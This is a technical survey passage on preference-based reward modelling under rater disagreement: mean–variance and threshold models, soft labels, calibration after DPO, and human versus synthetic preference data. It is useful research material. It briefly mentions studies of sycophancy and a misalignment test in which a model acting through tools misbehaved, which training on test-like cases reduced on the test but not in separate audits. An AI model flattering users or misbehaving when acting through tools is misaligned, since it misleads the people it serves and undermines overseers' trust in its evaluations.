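Bradley–Terry can represent disagreement only by moving the two rewards closer together. It therefore can't distinguish the two thank-you notes, which most judges called a tie, from the video game pair, on which people may hold firm and opposing views. A *mean–variance reward model* instead predicts an average reward for each response and a spread that represents how much people differ. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed an early version, and Zhang and colleagues changed how it is trained.

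In their version, a judge's preference depends on the difference between two rewards, each drawn from a normal distribution. A difference under 0.5 in either direction counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and a larger one as a significant preference. Suppose the average difference is zero for both the thank-you notes and the video game pair. If the standard deviation of the difference is 0.5 for the notes, the model predicts 68 percent ties and almost no significant preferences. If it is 3 for the video game pair, the model predicts 13 percent ties and 62 percent significant preferences for one response or the other. Bradley–Terry would give each response a 50 percent chance of being preferred in both cases.

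Zhang and colleagues trained the model to match the full distribution of votes, including ties and degrees of preference, whereas the earlier method used only which response won. They also tested a classifier that predicts how many raters will give a response each score from 1 to 5 and treats a high chance of 1s and 5s as a sign of disagreement.

| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
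|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, every vote | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean–variance, earlier method | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Mean–variance, graded votes | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Score classifier | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The paper's headline gain of 0.16 in AUROC is for the mean–variance model on MultiPref and the score classifier on HelpSteer2. The mean–variance model gained only about 0.09 on HelpSteer2. Even with the best AUROC, 0.648, the model ranks a contested pair and an uncontested pair in the wrong order about 35 percent of the time. That is good enough to help decide which pairs to send to more judges, but not to delete contested pairs automatically. Accuracy hardly changed as AUROC improved.

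### Why pairs alone don't fix the spread

If a reward model learns only from who won, many combinations of average and spread fit the data equally well. With normally distributed rewards, the chance that A beats B is

p = Φ((r_A − r_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

where r is the average reward, s is the spread and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages are 2 and 1 and both spreads are 1, p is 0.76. If the averages are 20 and 10 and both spreads are 10, p is still 0.76. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* proves that multiplying all the averages and spreads by the same number, or adding a constant to all the averages, never changes a prediction.

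This proof alone doesn't rule out learning which responses have larger spreads than others. But when each response appears in only one pair, the votes on that pair give a single number, p, from which to estimate two averages and two spreads. A 60/40 vote could come from a small difference in averages with small spreads or a large difference with large spreads. In the paper's experiments, the averages and spreads predicted by a model trained only on pairs were strongly correlated, so the spreads added little information.

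The proposed remedy is to ask two further questions about each response on its own: does it clear a low standard of quality, and does it clear a high one? Let τ₁ and τ₂ be the two thresholds, and let z₁ and z₂ be the values at which Φ equals the chance of clearing each. Then

s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s z₁

Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1. A response with an 84 percent chance of clearing the lower threshold and a 16 percent chance of clearing the higher one has an average of 0 and a spread of 1. A second response, with chances of 69 and 31 percent, also has an average of 0, but its spread is 2. Because of the wider spread, more people find the second response poor and more find it excellent.

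The cut-offs between ties, slight preferences and significant preferences in Zhang and colleagues' model serve part of the same purpose because they fix the scale of the reward difference, but they don't separate the spread of one response's reward from that of the other's.

### What the two thresholds add

The researchers trained models on several datasets with split votes and tested them on two benchmarks. RewardBench consists mostly of pairs with a clear winner, while PPE-P consists of human preferences from ordinary chat. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the response won and 0 if it lost. Lower scores are better, and always predicting 50 percent gives 0.25. The table shows results for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with threshold labels from DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

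| Training data and reward model | RewardBench accuracy | RewardBench Brier | PPE-P accuracy | PPE-P Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref: Bradley–Terry, hard labels | 75.9% | 0.194 | 57.1% | 0.295 |
| MultiPref: Bradley–Terry, soft labels | 71.7% | 0.209 | 59.3% | 0.236 |
| MultiPref: mean–variance | 73.2% | 0.201 | 57.7% | 0.242 |
| MultiPref: two thresholds | 80.4% | 0.167 | 58.2% | 0.239 |
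| HelpSteer3: Bradley–Terry, hard labels | 77.7% | 0.178 | 60.3% | 0.285 |
| HelpSteer3: Bradley–Terry, soft labels | 79.4% | 0.169 | 60.9% | 0.267 |
| HelpSteer3: mean–variance | 78.7% | 0.168 | 60.3% | 0.264 |
| HelpSteer3: two thresholds | 83.8% | 0.141 | 61.4% | 0.246 |

On PPE-P, the hard-label models picked the preferred response more than half the time, but their probabilities were less accurate than always predicting 50 percent. Soft labels reduced this overconfidence on both datasets. The two thresholds helped most on RewardBench, where disagreement matters least. On PPE-P, after training on MultiPref, models with the thresholds did slightly worse than ordinary Bradley–Terry with soft labels.

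The comparison also favours the new method because its threshold labels come from a strong external model, which the other reward models did not use. Some of the gain in accuracy may come from that model's ability to identify good responses. The theory also assumes that the threshold labels and the human votes depend on the same underlying reward, but when the labels come from one AI judge, a large spread may mean that the judge's score is hard to predict, whether or not people disagree.

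A developer can choose safer responses by subtracting a multiple of the spread from the average reward. Suppose response A has an average of 1.4 and a spread of 1, while B has an average of 1.0 and a spread of 0.2. A ranks higher by average, but B ranks higher by the reward that each response exceeds 90 percent of the time, which is about 0.12 for A and about 0.74 for B. When the researchers used this kind of ranking to choose among several responses to each of 500 prompts, the more cautious versions chose responses that a separate reward model scored higher. That reward model was the only standard, so the test doesn't show that the choices suited a divided public. Always picking the response with less spread may also favour bland answers.

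### A set of reward models

Another way to represent disagreement is to train several ordinary reward models whose scores can differ. The aim is *pairwise calibration*, where the share of models that score answer A higher matches the share of people who prefer it. In a set of five, three would score the long necklace answer higher and two the short one, and all five would score the correct answer about minutes higher. Training requires vote shares, but it doesn't require identifying the judges or dividing the public into groups.

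The set of reward models can be fairly small. If a developer drew 25 people at random and built a perfect reward model of each, the share of models preferring A on a pair with p = 0.6 would typically be off by about 0.1. Learning such models from votes is difficult. A set can match the shares even if some of its models don't resemble any real person, so a developer also has to look for models with strange preferences.

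A set of reward models can capture patterns that a separate spread for each response misses. If the people who like long answers about jewellery also like long answers about cooking, one model in the set can represent both preferences. A mean–variance model that treats the responses as independent would record disagreement on both topics but not the connection between them. The developer still has to decide how a language model should use the set, because averaging all the rewards again produces a single compromise score.

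### The cost on agreed items

Making a model less confident on every item helps on contested items and hurts on agreed ones. Bazaid and Zubiaga measured both effects in a study of sexist comments in three Arabic dialects. They trained two small language models as classifiers on each dialect separately and on all three together, and in each of these eight cases compared training on majority labels with training on vote shares (soft labels). The models classified single comments, not preference pairs, but the same question about soft labels applies to both.

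Soft labels brought the predictions closer to the vote shares on contested comments in seven of the eight comparisons, but moved them further away on unanimous comments in six. The overall distance from the votes still fell slightly on average, and accuracy on the majority label barely changed.

A general drop in confidence can produce both effects. Suppose a hard-label model gives two comments a 95 percent chance of being sexist, and a soft-label model gives both 85 percent. The error falls from 28 to 18 percentage points if two of three raters called the first comment sexist, but rises from 5 to 15 points if all three called the second one sexist. The average error across the dataset could improve or worsen depending on how many comments of each kind it contains.

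The model's apparent excess uncertainty may be partly an artefact of having only three raters. If the public splits 80/20 on a comment, three raters agree about half the time, and when they do, a model that correctly predicts 80 percent looks too uncertain. A fair test would need comments with many more votes. The effect of the extra doubt also depends on how the developer uses the probabilities. It could delay the removal of an obvious insult, but it could also usefully send a contested joke to a person for review.

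Soft labels didn't teach the classifiers to find contested comments reliably. AUROC ranged from 0.604 to 0.664 with soft labels, compared with 0.586 to 0.600 for a simple word-frequency model. One soft-label classifier marked 56 percent of the Egyptian comments as contested when only 25 percent were. Training a separate output for each rater was no more reliable. Developers should report calibration on agreed and contested items separately, since the overall figure can improve while calibration on one group gets worse.

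### Confidence about facts

Preference training could also affect how well a model's confidence tracks whether it is right. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) compared DPO, supervised fine-tuning and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, using Qwen3-4B-Instruct on seven tasks, including yes-or-no questions, school maths and trivia. For multiple-choice tasks, they measured confidence as the probability of the chosen option relative to the other valid options. For open answers, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No".

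| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Calibration error fell after DPO, although the paper's abstract states that DPO degraded the reliability of confidence. The fall was far smaller than after supervised fine-tuning, and the researchers attribute it to higher accuracy. AUROC did get worse, and nearly all of that drop came from the maths task, where it went from 0.773 to 0.629. Only about 6 percent of the maths answers were wrong after DPO, so that figure depends on relatively few errors.

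The detailed results still show poor calibration after DPO. Xie and colleagues sorted trivia answers by confidence and divided them into ten equal groups. After DPO, the fourth group had an average confidence of 0.000, although 27 percent of its answers were right. The sixth had an average confidence of 1.000, although only 62 percent were right. After supervised fine-tuning, the fourth and sixth groups had average confidences of 0.312 and 0.644, with 23 and 64 percent of their answers right. The original model already had extreme confidences, probably because of earlier reinforcement learning. The experiment therefore shows that supervised fine-tuning fixed the problem and DPO didn't, but it doesn't show that DPO would worsen the calibration of a well-calibrated model.

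The contrast between imitation and DPO on the necklace pair also explains this pattern. Suppose a model can't tell 100 yes-or-no questions apart, and the correct answer is "Yes" for 60 of them. Supervised training loss is lowest when the model gives "Yes" a 60 percent probability. If the reference model gives "Yes" and "No" equal probability and β is 0.05, as in the experiment, DPO loss is lowest when the model's odds of answering "Yes" are about 3,300 to 1. The model can become far too confident even when every label is correct, because the labels show which answer is right but not how well the model can tell.

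The design of the pairs may also have mattered. For maths and trivia, the chosen response was one of the model's own correct answers and the rejected response was an empty string. The winner of such a pair is about as clear as it can be, but the model can learn from it only that some answer is better than none. In separate training examples, the model did judge whether answers were correct. Pairing correct solutions with plausible wrong ones would better test how clear-cut data affects confidence.

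Extreme confidences make it hard to adjust a system that relies on them. Xie and colleagues built a system that looks up documents when the model's confidence in a trivia answer is below a threshold. With the original model, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions that triggered a lookup only from 25 to 31 percent. After supervised fine-tuning, the same change increased the share from 2 to 84 percent, so the developer could choose how cautious the system should be.

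One recommended remedy for overconfidence is a short round of supervised fine-tuning after preference training, using the model's own correct answers as examples. Fine-tuning on a maths dataset's original solutions lowered accuracy from 92.5 to 83.1 percent, while fine-tuning on the model's own solutions raised it to 94.6 percent. This method is for questions with checkable answers and doesn't train the model to recognise how opinion divides on contested ones.

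### One-sided answers

None of the studies described above separately tests whether training on clear-cut pairs makes a language model one-sided about moral or political questions. It might, because Blank and colleagues' work on sycophancy showed that pairs with no visible connection to a trait can still change it. If the stronger generator states opinions firmly and the weaker one hedges, a model might learn to take sides even from pairs about other subjects. But if the stronger generator is better at setting out several views, the model might become more balanced instead.

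*Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) studies models as answer writers, judges and debaters on questions without a consensus. Separating these roles is useful because a model that writes balanced answers may still pick a side when judging two other answers.

Developers often use AI judges to decide which version of a model is better. Zhang and colleagues found that an AI judge declared a winner in 73.8 percent of the MultiPref pairs where annotators' preferences diverged, almost the same as the 73.1 percent where annotators agreed. It did so in 76.0 percent of pairs with significant preferences in both directions. A developer who selects models by win rate may therefore reward whichever side of a disagreement the judge favours.

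Zhang and colleagues found examples in WildBench, a benchmark that uses an AI judge to score responses to real user requests. They used the score classifier to rank its prompts by how strongly raters were likely to disagree about the responses, then read the top 50. In 21 of them, some models had complied and others had refused, and the judge preferred compliance every time. In six others, a model had asked the user to clarify an ambiguous request, and the judge preferred a different response in five of the six. They suggest removing such prompts from general benchmarks. That makes the win rate fairer, but the developer then needs a separate test of how the model handles them.

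To test for overconfidence directly, a developer could train one copy of a model on clear-cut pairs and another on pairs with recorded vote splits, using the same prompts, loss and amount of data. Both copies would then answer a separate set of contested questions many times, at the same sampling settings. People with different views would classify the answers without knowing which copy wrote them. The developer would also test the original model to see whether any one-sidedness was there before training.

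Comparing the result with opinion polls would not be enough. If a poll splits 60/40, a model that explains both sides in every answer won't reproduce that split, but it isn't one-sided. A model that argues for one side 60 percent of the time and the other side 40 percent would match the poll, yet each user may see only one side. Developers therefore have to decide beforehand whether they want balance within each answer or across many answers.

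## Testing which data generalizes better

A model generalizes well if it performs well on prompts, topics and users unlike those in its training data. Most claims that human or synthetic pairs generalize better come from comparing two whole datasets. These differ in many ways, so comparing them doesn't reveal which difference caused the result.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Suppose a developer trains one copy of a model on maths pairs with checked answers and another on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users pick the better of two models' answers. If the first copy does better on new prompts, the clear winners may be the reason, but so may the maths. A comparison that isolates contestedness has to hold several things fixed:

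- **Prompts.** *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and gave them all the same test. Good results required large learned margins, but also training pairs that covered the kinds of comparison in the test. A dataset can therefore win because its prompts happen to resemble the test prompts.
- **Response writers.** Fixed generators can teach a model their habits instead of quality.
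- **Number of pairs, or their cost.** The two lead to different comparisons when one kind of pair costs a hundred times as much as the other.
- **Loss.** Pang and colleagues got useful training out of small-gap pairs by switching to a different loss for them.

The labeller should stay the same too, unless the experiment is about the labeller. The developer varies how far apart the responses are and how evenly judges split. The two are usually correlated, and most experiments vary only the first. Xiao and colleagues, for example, found that small reward gaps gave clearly lower win rates, but they didn't measure whether people disagreed about those pairs.

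### Whole datasets side by side

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) is an early broad comparison that used DPO to train the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 on each of 14 datasets and tested the results on 11 benchmarks. It held the loss and the starting model fixed, but little else. The starting model averaged 56.8. The best synthetic dataset, UltraFeedback, raised the average to 61.0, and the best human dataset, Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data, raised it to 58.1. Training on Chatbot Arena votes from 2024 instead lowered it to 51.5, mainly because the safety score fell from 91.8 to 58.1.

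The datasets ranged from about 7,000 to 500,000 pairs, but size doesn't explain UltraFeedback's lead. The Anthropic data scored 57.8 when the researchers cut it to 60,908 pairs, the same number as UltraFeedback. The two datasets still differed in their prompts and response writers, so the result doesn't show that AI labels are better than human ones.

### The same money

In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) fixed the budget instead. For the synthetic data, an 8-billion-parameter model wrote the prompts and two responses to each. A 32-billion-parameter model then judged every pair 32 times, and the majority verdict became the label. The human data came from existing datasets. The researchers trained three base models (Olmo-3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B), first to imitate the chosen responses and then with DPO.

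A human preference pair cost an estimated $1.30, based on a published crowdworker bill. A synthetic pair cost $0.0102 for helpfulness and $0.0194 for summarization, and repeated judging accounted for almost all of that cost.

| Budget | Human pairs | Synthetic helpfulness pairs | Synthetic summarization pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 76 | 9,800 | 5,200 |
| $1,000 | 769 | 98,000 | 51,500 |
| $13,000 | 10,000 | Not tested | Not tested |

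Synthetic data matched or beat human data at every budget where the researchers tried both. Most of its benefit came within the first few hundred dollars, and then results levelled off or got worse. Olmo's win rate on helpfulness fell from 87.6 to 79.4 percent at the $1,000 budget, and the share of its answers that stopped mid-sentence rose from 5.5 to 17.5 percent.

On helpfulness, the best human dataset, HelpSteer3, outperformed synthetic data only at a budget of $13,000, and only for Llama and Qwen. On summarization, human data never matched synthetic data. Training on 230 human pairs lowered Qwen's win rate from 41 to 20 percent, and recovering took about 6,000 pairs.

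The table also allows a comparison by number of pairs, which gives opposite results for the two tasks. For two of the three models, 10,000 human helpfulness pairs beat anything that up to 98,000 synthetic pairs achieved, so each human pair was more useful. In summarization, most of the synthetic gain came from the first 5,200 pairs, and 10,000 human pairs didn't reach the same level, so price can't explain the synthetic data's advantage there.

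The scoring may explain some of the difference between the two kinds of training data. An AI judge, gpt-oss-20b, compared each model's answer with a reference answer. On 50 summarization comparisons, it agreed with two of the researchers 78 and 66 percent of the time, and they agreed with each other 60 percent of the time, so it was about as reliable as they were. But its instructions were to decide on brevity and clean formatting before considering accuracy or coverage. Models trained on synthetic summaries wrote 92 tokens on average, and those trained on human data wrote 213. The judge was also supposed to give the ranking that most people would give, so a model that preserved a minority's preference might get no credit for it.

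The sources of human preference data differed greatly. Training on SHP, which infers preferences from Reddit scores, made every model less helpful than it was before training. Filtering SHP by topic and score didn't fix this.

Mixing human and synthetic data didn't help either. The researchers split $13,000 between the two, spending 95 to 99 percent on human data. Llama's win rate on summarization was 52 to 56 percent with the mixtures, compared with 59 percent for human data alone and 72 percent for the best synthetic run. In one case, Qwen on helpfulness, individual runs slightly beat the best single source, but the average of two runs did not.

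None of this measures the effect of contestedness. Each synthetic pair was two samples from one model, which are often close in quality. The judge gave its majority verdict about 90 percent of the time, but that shows only that the judge was consistent. HelpSteer3 had kept the annotations that agreed most with each other. So the human pairs in this comparison may well have been the more clear-cut ones.

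### Changing the labeller

Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, come closer to isolating the effect of who supplies the label. They took 155,577 human-labeled pairs from Arena, the organization behind Chatbot Arena, and had Gemini 3 Flash relabel them. They then trained small reward models on 45,000 pairs with human labels, on 110,000 other pairs with Gemini's labels, or on both sets together. Because both sets came from the same pool, their prompts and the models that wrote the responses were similar on average.

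When all pairs were weighted equally, training on the human labels gave the lowest loss on held-out pairs. Training on Gemini's labels did poorly, even though there were more than twice as many. The mixture gave a loss between the two, which fits Banerjee and colleagues' experiment, where mixing failed.

The mixture did best when the researchers learned a weight for each pair. Their method trains the reward model, calculates how the loss on a small trusted dataset would change if each training pair counted slightly more, adjusts the weights accordingly, and repeats. Unweighted mixing may therefore fail because it gives unhelpful labels the same influence as helpful ones. However, the weighted runs had the advantage of using thousands of trusted labels that the unweighted runs did not.

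Learned weights can also remove disagreement. Suppose the trusted labels for pairs like the necklace one all come from gift shoppers. Training on pairs where a phone reader chose the short answer would tend to raise the loss on the trusted set, so phone readers' choices would get less weight. A builder who wants to keep the disagreement has to choose trusted labels that reflect both preferences.

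### Sorting one dataset by agreement

Gooding and Mansoor (2023) came closest to testing the effect of contestedness itself, in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They made four training sets, each with 2,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. One set had the highest agreement among judges, one had the lowest, one had a balanced range, and one was selected at random. For instance, 22 judges split evenly over two summaries of a post about a road trip, while all 22 preferred the same summary of a post about dating a married man.

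They trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each set. On 1,267 random held-out comparisons, the balanced set gave the highest accuracy and the low-agreement set gave clearly the lowest. To test whether this held for a different kind of text, they compared the reward models' scores with expert ratings of news summaries. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

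| Training set | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Balanced range | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

Gooding and Mansoor conclude that preference data with a range of agreement is better than data with maximum agreement. The balanced set had higher correlations for coherence and relevance, but the high-agreement set did far better on factual consistency, and their averages are almost the same. The random set had a similar spread of agreement to the balanced set, yet it scored 0.69 on consistency and the balanced set scored 0.35. Such a large difference between similar datasets suggests that much of the variation is due to chance.

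The poor result for the low-agreement set is more convincing, since it holds for accuracy, all four ratings and the summaries a model wrote after training on the rewards. But it doesn't show that contested pairs are poor training data. Judges tend to agree when one summary is much better, so the low-agreement set also had the smallest quality gaps. Many of its disagreements may also have been resolvable through discussion. When the researchers who built the original dataset discussed their comparisons, their agreement rose to about 95 percent.

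In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues (2021) ran a tidier experiment on a different task, labelling tweets as offensive or not. Five people judged each tweet. The researchers built separate training sets of 900 tweets each for votes of 5–0, 4–1 and 3–2, balanced by topic and label, and tested classifiers separately on tweets with each vote split. The scores are F1, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1.

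| Trained on | Tested on 5–0 | Tested on 4–1 | Tested on 3–2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 votes | 0.847 | 0.763 | 0.552 |
| 3–2 votes | 0.662 | 0.639 | 0.567 |

Training on split votes rather than unanimous ones made performance much worse on clear tweets and only very slightly better on split ones. Training on unanimous votes also gave a higher score on a topic missing from the training data, 0.719 compared with 0.567. Replacing the 3–2 labels with random ones lowered the overall score from 0.639 to 0.505, so the 3–2 labels did contain some information.

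Each training label was the majority's choice, so the classifier never learned which votes were close. The majority's choice also counts as correct in the test. When opinion on a tweet is almost evenly split, the majority among five raters depends partly on chance, so no classifier can predict it reliably.

Training on how much annotators agreed may help more than dropping pairs. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes work from 2020 in which removing low-confidence comparisons generally didn't improve reward models. Kaufmann and colleagues kept MultiPref's pairs and added the level of agreement as a sign of how strong each preference was. Their model was more accurate than an ordinary Bradley–Terry model on new MultiPref pairs and scored 3.0 points higher on RewardBench. The pairs and their writers didn't change, so the vote counts must have been useful.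 Most RewardBench pairs have a clear winner, so the gain there is only weak evidence about contested questions.

### Right answers and matters of taste

Which data seems to generalize better depends partly on the test. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that verified, clear preferences substantially improved its reward models on every benchmark, and that several test sets contain pairs with a strong preference signal. Such tests favour clear training data and can't measure what a model has lost on contested pairs.

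Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) saw the difference at a large scale in *WorldPM*. They trained reward models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 15 million pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, treating the answer with more net votes in each pair as the preferred one. With more training data, all the models got better at spotting answers with planted errors or irrelevant content. On tests of maths, programming and knowledge, the 72B model improved steadily, while the 1.5B model didn't improve on any of these. On tests of subjective preference, no model improved, and some got worse.

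The researchers suspect a conflict over style between their models and the raters, because the models relied less on length as training went on, while many raters like long answers. Results on two AI-judged chat benchmarks support this. In both, the 72B model picked the best of 256 answers to each prompt. On Arena-Hard, whose judge is told to value concise answers, the picks kept improving until the model had trained on 10 million pairs. On AlpacaEval, whose judge has no such instruction, the picks were best at 0.6 million pairs.

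Style doesn't fully explain the results. After the researchers adjusted for length and formatting, the 72B model did better than the 7B one on most subjective tests, but more training data still didn't help. Results on HelpSteer2 didn't improve either, and the adjustment hardly changed them.

Disagreement in the test labels could also hide progress. The researchers measured the Bradley–Terry loss, which is 0.693 for a model that always predicts 50 percent. On pairs that split 60/40, even a perfect model can't get below 0.673, which is only 0.02 better. A model that gives the popular answer a 95 percent chance of winning has a loss of 1.23 on those pairs, although it ranks them correctly. Rising loss may therefore mean that the model became overconfident, not that it got worse at recognizing what people like. StackExchange voters may also have different preferences than the people who labelled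 the tests.

Later results suggest that the models did learn something about taste from the forum data. The researchers fine-tuned reward models on about 7,000 HelpSteer2 pairs, either directly or after training on StackExchange. After adjusting for style, the 72B model's accuracy on Chatbot Arena preferences was 66.7 percent with the StackExchange training and 64.8 percent without it. A small set of carefully labelled pairs may be enough to adapt a model's general knowledge to what a particular group of people wants.

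### New questions and new populations

A model could also generalize by predicting how opinion divides on questions it hasn't seen. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on multiple-choice questions from surveys of Americans, using the share of people who chose each option as a soft label. Jo measured error as how far the model's probabilities would have to move along the scale of options to match the survey shares. On new questions, the error averaged 0.22 before training and 0.13 afterwards.

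Jo then trained the model on one topic at a time, such as religion or the environment. Training on almost any topic brought the model closer to public opinion on the others. Training on politics and COVID helped most with questions about trust in institutions.

Part of this may come from a general loss of confidence. Softening all the original model's probabilities by the same amount, without teaching it any opinions, reduced the error from 0.22 to 0.17, which is over half of the improvement from training. The experiment across topics had no such control, so it doesn't show how much the model learned about the links between people's views.

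The training also had side effects. The model trained on opinion surveys became less accurate on a general knowledge test. Another, trained on answers from the game show *Family Feud*, did better on that test but began to leave stories unfinished and jokes without a punchline.

Accuracy can also rise while variety falls. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) fine-tuned models on a values survey and tested them on answers from 12 countries. Accuracy rose by 8 to 15 points, while the spread of the models' answers shrank. The answers still matched the real distributions better overall, because their averages were closer. For the Tülu model, earlier general supervised fine-tuning had already removed half the spread, and preference training restored a little of it.

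Neither experiment trains a model on preference pairs with recorded votes and then tests it on a population missing from the training data. A builder can easily adjust for a change in population if they know how each group votes, as with the shoppers and phone readers who judged the necklace pair, but not if the dataset stores only the overall vote share. On a clear-cut pair like the one about minutes, p hardly changes whatever the mix of groups.

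Training examples that closely resemble a test can also make a model seem to generalize better than it does. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic report that training on cases like those in a misalignment test improved scores on that test but not on separate audits. Training Claude to advise users on ethical dilemmas reduced misbehaviour on the test to zero, although the test had the model act through tools rather than give advice. They didn't compare kinds of preference pair, but their result is a good reason to include tests that look nothing like the training data.

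### An experiment that isolates contestedness

No published experiment separates the size of the gap from the split in the votes. To do so, a researcher needs all four combinations:

| | Nearly all judges agree | Judges split about 60/40 |
|---|---|---|
| **Each judge has a strong preference** | The minutes question | Help with the video game, or a refusal |
| **Each judge has a slight preference** | One answer with and without a spelling mistake | Two similar thank-you notes |

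Existing datasets can supply candidate pairs. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* uses about 8,000 pairs from MultiPref and 20,000 from HelpSteer3, all with several annotations. Zhang and colleagues analysed four votes per MultiPref pair, which is too few to sort the pairs, because 16 percent of pairs on which people split 60/40 would look unanimous. With 25 votes, the researcher could call a pair clear-cut if at least 24 agree. About 91 percent of pairs that split 98/2 would pass, but only one in 20,000 of those that split 60/40. Judges should also rate the strength of their preference and see some pairs twice, so that the researcher can remove splits caused by carelessness.

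Four groups of 2,000 pairs would need 200,000 votes, which would cost $260,000 at the price Banerjee and colleagues assume. The groups should have the same mix of topics, and each response writer should have as many winning responses as losing ones. Where possible, the same prompt should supply both a clear-cut pair and a contested one. For example, the long necklace answer could be paired with the short one in the clear-cut pair and with an answer about watches in the contested pair.

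The researcher would train two copies of the same model on each group, one with a single randomly drawn vote per pair and one with the vote shares. Another copy trained on random labels would show how much of the result comes from the responses alone. The researcher would use the same loss throughout and repeat each run with several random seeds and dataset sizes. Dataset size matters because one vote on a 60/40 pair is weak evidence of which response is more popular. Even after 100 votes, the estimate has a standard error of 5 points, half the gap between 60% and an even split.

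The tests should cover new clear-cut pairs, new contested pairs with many votes, and topics missing from training. The judges should be people, including a group who supplied no training labels. The researcher should report results on clear-cut and contested questions separately.

If contested pairs do badly when labeled with single votes but well when labeled with vote shares, the hard labels are the problem. If pairs with slight preferences do badly even when judges agree, Gooding and Mansoor's low-agreement data probably did worst because the gap between responses was small, not because judges disagreed. If contested pairs with strong preferences do badly on clear-cut tests but predict a new group's votes well, a developer has to decide which result matters more for the model's users.
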